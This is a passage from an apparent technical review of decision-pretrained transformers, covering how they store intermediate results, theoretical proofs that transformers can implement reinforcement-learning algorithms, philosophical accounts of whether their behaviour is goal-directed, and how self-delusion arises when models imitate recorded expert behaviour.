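In both task types, the model stores intermediate results, such as positions, angles and marks, in the tokens for recorded moves and uses them when it chooses an action. The order of the input may have contributed to this. Fang and Rajan put the query last, so the model had to process the record before it received the starting location. Lee and colleagues put the query first, which allows the network to take a particular location into account as it processes the record.

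Fang and Rajan's account is still a hypothesis, although it rests on more than the model's behaviour. Their interventions block attention, but a more direct test would replace the stored angle with a different one and check whether the model changed direction. They also analysed in detail only the best of several trained models for each task type, although a six-layer model for the tree mazes showed broadly similar patterns.

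### What transformers can implement in theory

These DPTs apparently did not run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but transformers can. Existence proofs show that some set of weights makes a transformer carry out the algorithm, while convergence proofs show that training leads to such weights, usually under restrictive conditions.

Lin, Bai and Mei gave existence proofs that a network can implement LinUCB, Thompson sampling and UCB-VI, an upper-confidence-bound method for tasks with several states. For LinUCB, the constructed network's successive layers run a fast form of gradient descent to estimate the task's hidden parameters. Their result that a trained model imitates the averaged expert covers only the model's outputs, not how it computes them. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call the constructed weights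 overly complicated and say there is no evidence that a network can learn them. The cross-domain result by He and colleagues is also an existence proof.

Some results go further than showing that suitable weights exist, but don't show that training finds them. Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that weights implementing temporal-difference learning, the method of correcting value estimates that He and colleagues also used, are a global minimiser of a pretraining loss, which means that no other weights achieve a lower loss. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, prove a similar result for softmax attention, the kind used in ordinary transformers, in the limit of very long contexts and many layers. Training may still fail to find a global minimiser, and quite different weights may do equally well. The proof by Xie and colleagues also requires very focused attention. If the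 discount factor is 0.9, more than 95% of the attention from each state must go to records of that same state, which leaves little room for learning from similar states.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) provides existence and convergence proofs. In its training method, a teacher program calculates one update of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the transformer learns to predict the result. The paper covers SARSA, which estimates the value of actions under the current policy, and actor-critic, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together.

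Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, extend this approach to Q-learning, which has to find the best action in the next state $s'$. Their two-layer transformer uses a smooth approximation. Its first layer gives each possible next action $a$ the weight

$$w(a)=\frac{e^{Q(s',a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)/\tau}},$$

where $Q$ is the current value estimate and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The second layer uses the weighted average of the values to update the estimates. If two actions have values of 1 and 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.2, the better one gets a weight of 92%. Lowering the temperature brings this closer to simply taking the best action, but makes training slower. In the worst case, halving it requires about 32 times as many training steps.

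Both convergence proofs are local, so they apply only when training starts close to a solution. In the experiments, training still reached the predicted structure from small random weights, so convergence may be easier than the theorems imply. But Mo and colleagues had already built much of the structure into the setup. Their input lists the features of every possible next action, and a fixed mask determines which tokens can attend to which. They also set all weights outside sixteen selected blocks to zero.

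The teacher matters even more for the comparison with DPTs. A DPT's training target is only the best action, which contains no update rule, so we can't infer from the convergence proofs what a DPT will learn to compute. Wang, Chandra and Zhang find it unsurprising that supervised pretraining produces something like a reinforcement-learning algorithm, because the network has learned to imitate one. Xie and colleagues likewise include the DPT among methods whose training targets already contain the update rule. That is correct for algorithm distillation and for the teachers in the convergence proofs, but not for DPTs.

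### Search, goals and world models

The evidence is strongest for world models, at least in the sense of a map. Fang and Rajan's models inferred the layout of new environments although no training target described it. Many people expect a world model to predict what will happen next, which a map need not do. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that a world model also forms in an agent trained on reward in the game Crafter, so world models are not specific to prediction objectives.

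Fang and Rajan found no set of candidate routes with a score for each, so there is no evidence that their DPTs are learned optimisers. But neither task requires scoring routes. On an open grid, knowing the direction of the reward is enough, and in a tree there is only one route between two locations that doesn't double back. A grid with walls, where some routes are longer than others, would be a better test. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a trained recurrent network plans in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Mo and colleagues' transformer comes closer to being a learned optimiser than the DPTs do because it compares actions by their estimated values, but its teacher program used the same comparison to calculate the training targets.

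The DPTs represent where the reward is, but representing this fact about the current task is different from having an objective that ranks possible outcomes. A model trained on labels that led away from the reward could have used the same map and angle and reversed only the last step. On Fang and Rajan's account of the grid, the pursuit of reward therefore lies in how the network turns an angle into an action.

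The study provides little evidence about exploration because all its contexts were fixed. The model never had to choose what to observe, and in the grid the surrounding program always took the action to which the model gave the highest probability. To explain how a DPT represents uncertainty about the reward's location, researchers would need to do a similar analysis of a model that gathers its own context.

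## Does its behaviour count as goal-directed?

A DPT tries several arms, settles on a good one and chooses differently when the rewards in its record change. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether it pursues a goal, because they define pursuing a goal differently. Some accounts of agency are based only on what a system does. Others depend on what it would do if its actions had different effects, or on how it came to behave as it does.

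### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't tell us why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it switches the heating on when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "it wants to keep the room at the set temperature". The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for a game-playing computer. The paper gives the example of the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers,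 while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

The DPT resembles the Go network. Nobody could predict which arms it will pull by working through its weights by hand, but we can correctly predict that it will try several arms and settle on a good one by describing it as wanting high reward and knowing only what is in the record.

The same description can also give wrong predictions. Suppose arm A averages 0.6 in every task, while arm B averages 0.7 in 55% of tasks and 0 in the rest. If the record contains no pulls of B, B's expected reward is 0.385, so an agent that wanted reward would take A. An ideal DPT model gives B a probability of 55%, so in offline deployment it takes B. We predict its choices better if we ascribe to it a desire to pull the arm most likely to be best.

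Dennett also described a design stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from what it was built to do. We can predict an ideal DPT exactly, without mentioning desires, from the fact that it outputs the probability that each arm is the best. The DPT therefore counts as goal-directed if the alternative to the intentional stance is to calculate with its weights, but someone who knows how it was trained doesn't need that stance.

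### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They define a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. An observer first considers the two hypotheses equally likely, then watches what the system does and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the observed outputs over all candidate goals, and $M_d$ is the same average over all candidate devices. Both averages weight each candidate by the observer's prior belief in it.

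In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a candidate goal. A candidate device moves according to its last move and the type of square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, they favoured the device hypothesis by a much larger margin.

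Suppose a DPT names the best arm in ten new five-armed bandits after reading a long record of each. An agent that seeks the best arm and makes a mistake 10% of the time would get all ten right with a probability of 0.35. A device that ignores the rewards and picks at random would do so about once in ten million attempts, so the DPT looks far more like an agent than like this device. But the observer could also consider a device that calculates from the record which arm is probably best. If this device makes up 1% of the prior weight on devices, the probability of "agent" is still about 99%. If it makes up nearly all of that weight, the probability falls to about 50%.

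The answer therefore depends on which devices the observer considers and how simple they seem. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability. They also note that an observer who allows every computable device and ignores computing time can describe any agent as a device with a limited increase in complexity, because one of those devices is a program that computes what an agent would do.

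### If its actions had different effects

A system can also produce a good result by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

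They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way 25% of the time. Going right gives it a 70% chance of the cheese. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left. In symbols, let $\tilde D$ be the mouse's decision rule and $\tilde U$ the rule that determines its reward. The experimenter looks for two settings, $u$ and $u'$, such that

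$$P\big(\tilde D\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U=u)\big)\neq P\big(\tilde D\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U=u')\big),$$

where "do" means that the experimenter imposes the setting and holds everything else fixed. The response must also disappear when the decision no longer affects anything. If the mouse ended up on a random square whatever it chose, it would have no reason to change its choice when the cheese moved.

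On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they consider the reinforcement learning training process an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because its behaviour is fixed once training ends.

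A trained DPT adapts in context, with its weights fixed. If an experimenter swaps the payouts of two arms in a new task, the model settles on a different arm. The experiment with scrambled controls matches the definition even more closely, because the actions had new effects and the DPT still learned how to reach the goal. The remark about fixed policies therefore doesn't apply to the DPT, although it adapts only to the kinds of change that its training tasks contained.

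The trained model seems less goal-directed when its output has no effect. Suppose the program ignores the DPT's output, pulls arms at random and adds the results to the record. An ideal DPT would still put more and more probability on the best arm, and if the experimenter swapped the payouts, its output would shift to the new best arm. Its output had no effect during training either. Like a weather forecast, it tracks a fact whether or not anyone acts on it. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the model therefore does not adapt for the sake of its output's effects.

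This result isn't specific to the DPT, however. A network trained by reward would probably also keep favouring the best arm if its outputs were ignored only after training, because it wouldn't have been trained in that situation. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent knows about the change, which for most trained networks requires retraining.

A DPT can also adapt through retraining, but here it differs from the reward-trained network. If experimenters retrained the reward-trained network while ignoring its outputs, its rewards would no longer depend on its choices, so training would not teach it to choose the best arm. A DPT retrained under the same conditions would receive the same labels as before and become the same model. The effects of actions influence its training only through the labeller, who works out the best action in each task. If those effects change, someone has to collect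 new records and calculate new labels. DPT training therefore passes the test only if we include the people who choose the labels, much as the thermostat passes only if we include its designers.

The verdict also depends on which variables are in the model. In the argument about ignored outputs, the arm the DPT names and the arm the program pulls are separate variables. If they were a single variable, removing the effect of the DPT's output would mean making all arms give the same reward. There would then be no best arm to track, and the DPT would come much closer to passing. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence and write that choosing variables amounts to choosing a frame for describing the system.

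### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises that function. To avoid assuming perfect skill, they consider a range of imperfect optimisers. For a single decision, an optimiser of utility $U$ that is in situation $s$ takes action $d$ with probability

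$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

With $\beta=0$, it acts at random, and as $\beta$ increases it takes the best action more and more often. The score for a policy $\pi$ with $n$ possible actions is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right].$$

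MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better the best-fitting optimiser predicts the policy than a random guess does. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

For a DPT, we can replace the cheese with the best of five arms. With an empty record, the model gives each arm a 20% probability and scores 0. If a longer record makes it pick the best arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5%, it scores about 1.15 out of a maximum of 1.61. A program that always pulls the third arm scores 0, since each arm is equally likely to be the best. By this measure, the DPT becomes strongly goal-directed as it gathers evidence.

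Even a simple system can get a high score. A thermostat that always responds correctly to two equally common conditions scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The maximum also grows with the number of options and decisions, and in a bandit the DPT scores higher mostly because there are more wrong answers to avoid. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean that it is a more sophisticated agent than the thermostat.

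The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the goal. Multiplying the utility function by −1 leaves the score unchanged, because $\beta$ can be negative. On average over tasks, an ideal DPT trained on worst-arm labels would therefore get the same score with respect to reward as one trained on best-arm labels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than random.

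The choice of utility function matters more. In a grid with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 with respect to the grid's own reward, but a policy that took a random action 10% of the time scored only 2.4. When the algorithm could search for the utility function that best fitted the second policy, the score rose to 26.1. A DPT that samples its actions also takes some that look like mistakes, so its score could depend heavily on whether we measure it against the reward in each round, the total over all rounds, or the chance of naming the best arm. At one extreme, every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

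Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated bandit. Nobody seems to have published a MEG score for a DPT.

### Learning from reward

On the accounts so far, how a system acquired its behaviour doesn't matter, except where its creation process counts as part of the system. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this history determines whether something is an agent. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something about the environment. A DPT easily meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, but Butlin thinks it is a mistake to call AlexNet an agent.

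Butlin therefore proposes two conditions:

1. Through a process that includes learning, the system has come to match at least some of its outputs to its inputs.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. It must be influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

Networks trained by reinforcement learning to play video games meet both conditions, because an early move can become more likely when it leads to points later. AlexNet does not, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Butlin also considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy an optimal policy. It may behave exactly like a reward-trained agent, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because instrumental value influenced only the source of its training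 data.

Unlike the copying network in the example, which learns a fixed rule from states to actions, a DPT also learns after training, by reading its record. In the task with scrambled controls, that record shows where each action led, and the model uses this to reach the goal. Its own actions determine what it reads next. This in-context process clearly uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, although the DPT's training, which consists of separate records with a correct answer for each, seems not to.

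The open question is whether the *function* of that process is to promote reward. Butlin holds that if learning preserves a feature because of some effect it has, the feature's function is to produce that effect. Training preserved the DPT's weights because they predicted labels well, not because they led to reward. On this reading, the DPT's function is to predict, and it isn't an agent.

A good reply to this is that Butlin counts R-Max as an agent, and R-Max promotes reward because programmers wrote it to do so. R-Max is a program that learns where actions lead and which states are rewarding, then calculates which sequence of actions will earn the most reward. If programmers can give a system the function of promoting reward by writing its code, it isn't obvious why they can't do so by choosing labels that mark the most rewarding action. Butlin could answer that R-Max's code refers to reward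 and its later consequences, while the DPT's loss refers only to labels. The disagreement would then be about whether the training loss or the trained model's own procedure matters more.

Butlin holds that systems that solve plain bandit problems generally aren't agents, however they were trained, because pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the environment. This is debatable, since a pull does change what the player knows, and a player may pull an arm only to gain that knowledge.

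Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding kind of agency, acting for reasons, which systems can have if they use a model of the environment to search forward through possible actions. The maze-solving DPTs that Fang and Rajan studied have a map, but there is no evidence that they search through routes when they choose a move. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, likewise want agency to be open to internal inspection. They ask for action that is grounded in beliefs and desires, follows coherently from a world model and is traceable to its causes. The maze models meet the world-model and traceability conditions fairly well. Their stored positions work somewhat like beliefs, but nobody has found anything in the models that works like a desire.

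### The sceptical case

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that behavioural tests confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is again equally good.

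These cases are less of a problem than they seem. MEG is zero in both, but MacDermott and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness isn't evidence of its absence. The practical response is to test the system in another environment. For example, an experimenter can't learn a DPT's goal from its pulls in a bandit whose arms all give the same reward, but can put the same model in a bandit whose arms give different rewards.

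Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. For a DPT, the possible goals include high reward, the arm with the highest average, and the arm the labeller would name. Experimenters can separate some of these. The example of an arm that is probably best but has a low expected reward separates the first two. The retrained models in the reward-poisoning study learned to choose arms with high true rewards even when the recorded rewards were false, so they weren't simply pursuing high numbers in the record. Each test rules out some descriptions, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a finer distinction is always possible.

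The standard methods also assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. With two mice, each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become intractable. This isn't a problem for a DPT in an ordinary bandit, but it would matter in a setting like the reward-poisoning study, where an attacker was learning to exploit the DPT.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different networks can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. A further classifier, trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights, did no better than chance.

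One way of reading goals from weights failed in this experiment, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that the type of classifier may be to blame. In most cases, one could presumably tell which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both, so the information isn't missing from the weights. Fang and Rajan studied their networks' activity instead of the raw weights, but their method still has to start afresh with each network, as we would expect if the sceptical argument is right.

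A related objection is that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese while searching only for something yellow. The objection fits the DPT well, since its map would be just as useful to a model that avoids reward.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the framework used to model it. They don't reject such measurements as a practical tool, provided researchers state their assumptions. Their disagreement with Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues is smaller than their title suggests, since both groups also say their results depend on the choice of variables. A result that depends on a framework isn't arbitrary, because once an observer has fixed the variables, the candidate goals and the alternatives, whether a DPT's behaviour fits the framework is a matter of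 fact.

### A few lines of code

A hand-written Thompson sampler is a useful comparison because it takes only a few lines of code and we know exactly how it works. It stores an estimate of each arm's average reward and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws one plausible value for every arm, pulls the arm with the highest value and updates that arm's estimate.

Dennett's stance, the calculation by Orseau and colleagues and MEG consider only behaviour, so they give the same result for the sampler and the DPT wherever the two behave alike. On the causal definition, both adapt when the payouts change, and both keep favouring the best arm when a program ignores their outputs. A thermostat whose heater was replaced with a cooler would keep turning the cooler on when the room was cold, while a sampler or a suitably trained DPT that received warmth as its reward would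 learn to leave it off.

If the hand-written sampler counts as goal-directed on any of these accounts, so does the DPT. Only accounts that depend on a system's internal workings could count the sampler but not the DPT, and on those accounts the sampler has the stronger case. It explicitly compares the arms by their estimated rewards, which is close to what researchers look for in a learned optimiser, and nobody has shown that a DPT does the same.

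Many people will feel that a few lines of code can't have a goal. If they are right, the DPT needs something that the sampler lacks in order to have one. The two differ mostly in skill and in where their procedures came from. The DPT learned its procedure from labelled examples, along with facts that the programmer of a sampler would have to supply, such as how rewards are distributed and which arms tend to give high rewards together. This makes the DPT more flexible and shows how much a prediction objective can teach, but it doesn't give the DPT a goal that the sampler lacks.

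An agent trained by reward differs from the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) in its history. Training strengthened the agent's choices because of what they led to, as Butlin requires, and retraining would change those choices if they stopped having these effects. In an ordinary bandit, this difference may not show in the agent's behaviour. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues found that the DPT ended with a higher return than the reward-trained RL², so an observer who assumed that the more successful system had been trained to seek reward would have been wrong. The two systems should behave differently in tasks where an action is useful only for the information it reveals, because reward can teach a network to take that action and the DPT's labels cannot.

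Several more specific criteria can be applied to trained DPTs without first agreeing on a definition of agency:

| Criterion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to reward | Met | Its choices follow the rewards in its record, and false rewards mislead it. |
| Finds new means to an end | Partly met | It took shortcuts through squares that the recorded walk had never visited, but only in grids with a familiar layout. |
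| Seeks information | Untested | In theory, it should avoid actions that are useful only for what they reveal. |
| Has goals that last beyond the task | Unmet | It starts each task with the same weights and no memory of earlier tasks, and no label refers to anything outside the current task. |
| Chooses its own goals | Unmet | The rule for choosing labels determines which outcome it pursues. |

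## Does the result carry over to prediction of recorded behaviour?

A DPT is trained to predict the best action in each task, but records of behaviour show only what somebody did next, such as the move a chess player made or the word a writer chose. A model can predict such records perfectly and still choose badly when a program carries out its predictions. This can happen because the people in the records acted on information missing from them, or because many of those people played badly and usually followed a good opening move with a mistake.

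### A prize, a frog and an informed expert

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem of missing information with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns to predict records that contain only which box the expert opened and what was in it.

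The model predicts the expert correctly. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

Suppose a program draws a box from the model's 50–50 prediction, gets box 1 and adds this choice to the record. The record is now identical to one in which the expert opened box 1, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have for box 2. The true chance is 50%, because a random draw doesn't depend on where the prize is. This is self-delusion, in which a predictor treats its own generated action as evidence about the world. If the box contains the frog, the model's training gives no guidance about what comes next, because none of the expert's records ended that way.

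Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. If the action counts as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid a,\theta)\;P(a\mid\theta)\;P(\theta).$$

If the action counts as an intervention, meaning that somebody imposed it without knowing $\theta$, the formula becomes

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid a,\theta)\;P(\theta).$$

The sign $\propto$ means the results are scaled so that the probabilities of all possible hidden facts add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would choose $a$ if $\theta$ were true. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action, but not when the action was drawn at random. Without this factor, the probability of each arrangement stays at 50% until someone looks in the box. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing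 actions with the second formula amounts to Thompson sampling.

### Locking on to the wrong arm

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a five-armed bandit in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best chooses each pull by sampling from its predictions of what the expert would do.

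The table shows how a single pull changes the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any given other arm, is best.

| Result of the pull | Pull counted as evidence | Pull counted as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Odds × 18 | Odds × 3 |
| No payout | Odds × 2 | Odds × 1/3 |

The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so an imitator that mistakenly counts its own pull as evidence multiplies the odds that the arm is best by six. A missing payout lowers those odds by less than the pull raises them, so the imitator becomes more confident in an arm whenever it pulls it, even when the arm pays nothing.

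This imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of its three 20-round runs and found the best arm in the third. In one of the two failed runs, it pulled the same bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds and collected only five payouts. When pulls counted as interventions, the imitator tried more arms early on, and across its three runs it chose the best arm in 14 of the last 15 pulls.

Three runs are only an illustration, but calculating the odds gives the same result. Once the deluded imitator is almost certain of a wrong arm, its odds for that arm over the true best one grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round in the long run. For the imitator that treats its own actions as interventions, those odds shrink by about a third per round. Both imitators calculate their probabilities exactly, so a larger network or more records of the expert would not remove the error.

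The error goes away when the record already contains what the expert knew. If the boxes were made of glass and the record described their contents, the choice of box would add no information. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect self-delusion to matter little where observations are rich. Driving is an intermediate case, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses it to illustrate a related problem. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on an indicator on the dashboard. If the camera misses the hazard, a model may learn to brake whenever the indicator is on. Once the model braked, the indicator would come on and cause it to keep braking.

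### Why the DPT avoids self-delusion

In the DPT's training data, the labeller's knowledge affects only the label, which is never part of the context. The contexts are also compliant, so each action in them depends only on the record so far. The proof by Lee and colleagues shows why this is enough. For a record $D$ of states $s_j$, actions $a_j$, rewards $r_j$ and next states $s'_j$, the probability of task $\tau$ is

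$$P(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\prod_j P(a_j\mid s_j,D_{j-1})\,P(r_j,s'_j\mid \tau,s_j,a_j).$$

The factor for the action doesn't depend on the task $\tau$, so it cancels, leaving the intervention formula. An ideal DPT therefore treats the actions in its context as interventions, although nothing in its training refers to causes.

To train a DPT on the two boxes, an experimenter would flip a coin to decide which box to open, record what was inside and label the record with the box that holds the prize. Half of the records that begin with box 1 would contain a frog, and their label would be box 2. The model would learn that it can locate the prize only after seeing what was in the opened box. When a program later draws boxes from the model's predictions, those draws give no more information about the prize's location than the coin flips did.

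### Contexts that contain an expert's choices

The protection comes from the contexts, so experimenters can remove it without changing the loss or the network. Lee and colleagues did this in the bandit model they trained on contexts with extra pulls of the best arm. In each context, they reserved 10% to 100% of the pulls for the best arm and divided the rest randomly among all five arms. On average, the best arm got about 64% of the pulls and each of the others 9%, very close to the expert's habits in the simulation by Ortega and colleagues.

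Offline, the model's tendency to avoid rarely tried arms was good inference, because someone who knew the best arm had chosen many of the pulls. Lee and colleagues did not test the model online, so how it would behave there can only be inferred from the way its training contexts were built. The pulls in its context would be its own, but it would still treat them as partly an expert's. Suppose it had pulled one arm ten times in a row, for an average reward of 0.3. An ideal ordinary DPT would give that arm a probability of about 1% of being the best. An ideal model trained on the expert-biased contexts would give it a probability above 95%, because ten identical pulls are very unlikely in those contexts unless the arm is the best. Such a model could easily keep pulling a poor arm.

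In tasks with several steps, the version of the DPT in Lee and colleagues' theorem also treats its own actions as optimal, but only until the episode ends. The actions and rewards then join the context as ordinary interactions, and the list of supposedly optimal actions starts again empty.

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a different way to prevent self-delusion. At each step of training, the model predicts what the expert would do, and a program draws an action from this prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows the task, then reveals the action they would have taken. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but only the model's own action enters the record. This is counterfactual teaching, since the target is an action that nobody carried out. If $Q$ stands for the expert's behaviour averaged over tasks, the ideal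 model satisfies

$$P(a_t\mid a_{<t},o_{<t})=Q\big(a_t\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t}),o_{<t}\big).$$

The DPT's training is very similar to counterfactual teaching. In both, someone who knows the task supplies the target, and the target stays out of the record. The main difference is that counterfactual teaching uses records that the model itself produces, while the DPT's contexts exist before training starts. This doesn't affect an ideal model if the contexts are compliant and cover the same records, but it can affect a real network. Wang, Pan and colleagues therefore mixed in records that their model had generated, which brings DPT training even closer to counterfactual teaching.

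DAgger, an older imitation learning method, also asks an expert to label situations the student has got into. It does this to cover situations that the expert's demonstrations never reach, and a student that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from it. But self-delusion affects even a perfect predictor, so Ortega and colleagues consider the expert's answers necessary whenever the expert has information hidden from the student.

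Recorded demonstrations cannot replace such an expert. If the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because it may come from a different task. With the two boxes, every recording that begins with box 1 ends with the prize, so even an unlimited collection contains no frogs. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about what the expert knew. They describe building these assumptions into training as an open problem.

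### Playing as if someone weaker will take over

Recorded behaviour usually comes from players of varying skill. A common way to get good actions from such data is to condition on success. For example, a Decision Transformer takes the desired outcome as input and predicts the actions that went with it in the data. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that conditioning on success can fail even when the players had no hidden information.

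In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is obviously to play three diamonds. The model, however, learns from players who choose every card at random. One game in eight consists of three diamonds, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. Among the winning games,

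$$P(\text{diamond first}\mid\text{win})=\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/4}=\frac13,\qquad P(\text{heart first}\mid\text{win})=\frac23.$$

A model that plays according to these probabilities starts with a heart two times out of three and wins two-thirds of its games. If it always played the most likely card, it would start with a heart every time and win only half its games.

After a first diamond, the same model would always play two more, since no other continuation wins. Starting with a diamond would then be completely safe. But the prediction for the first card reflects what random players did next, so the model chooses that card as if a weaker player were going to make the remaining moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

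DPT labels avoid this failure. The labeller chooses the best first card assuming that the best cards follow, so the label is a diamond even if every game in the context was random. But the labels can be too optimistic, because the labeller assumes that someone who knows the task will make the remaining moves, whereas the model may be unable to identify the right move at a later step.

### What retraining repairs

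Douglas and colleagues propose letting the model play and retraining it on the games it wins. In the card game, the model already plays the right second and third cards after a diamond, so it wins every game that it starts with a diamond and half of those that it starts with a heart. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of a diamond over a heart, and the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite task with a win-or-lose outcome at the end, provided the original players took each action some of the time.

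The test used a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. Against an opponent who moved at random, the model scored 0.71 per game when it went first and was conditioned on winning, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83, while a perfect player would score close to 1. Measured incoherence did not fall steadily, though the theorem guarantees that only in the limit.

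A second experiment dealt with self-delusion. The task was to open a padlock by setting 15 switches, ten of which had the same correct setting in every game while the other five varied. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. The model could learn only the fixed part, but after flipping the last switches it still predicted that the lock would open. The researchers retrained it on its own attempts, with the unsuccessful ones marked as failures. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected the model's false expectation of success but did not give it the experts' knowledge of the five varying settings.

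The results have to come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text ends up in its own training data with nothing to show whether the text was right, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions.

### How ordinary text compares

In text, each word is an action, and the writer's knowledge and intentions are often hidden. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that answers a question about a research paper and guesses that the author is Maxwell. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats the name in its own answer as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues on that basis.

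Ordinary text lacks most of what protects a DPT from such errors, but some kinds of text come closer than others.

| What DPT training provides | Ordinary text | Text that comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| The target is the best action | The target is whatever the author wrote next | Worked solutions |
| Earlier actions don't reflect hidden facts | Authors often know more than they write down | Records of trial and error |
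| A good answer follows even a bad record | Mistakes often go unmentioned | Corrections |
| Results follow actions | This is true of some text | Laboratory notes, bug reports with program output |

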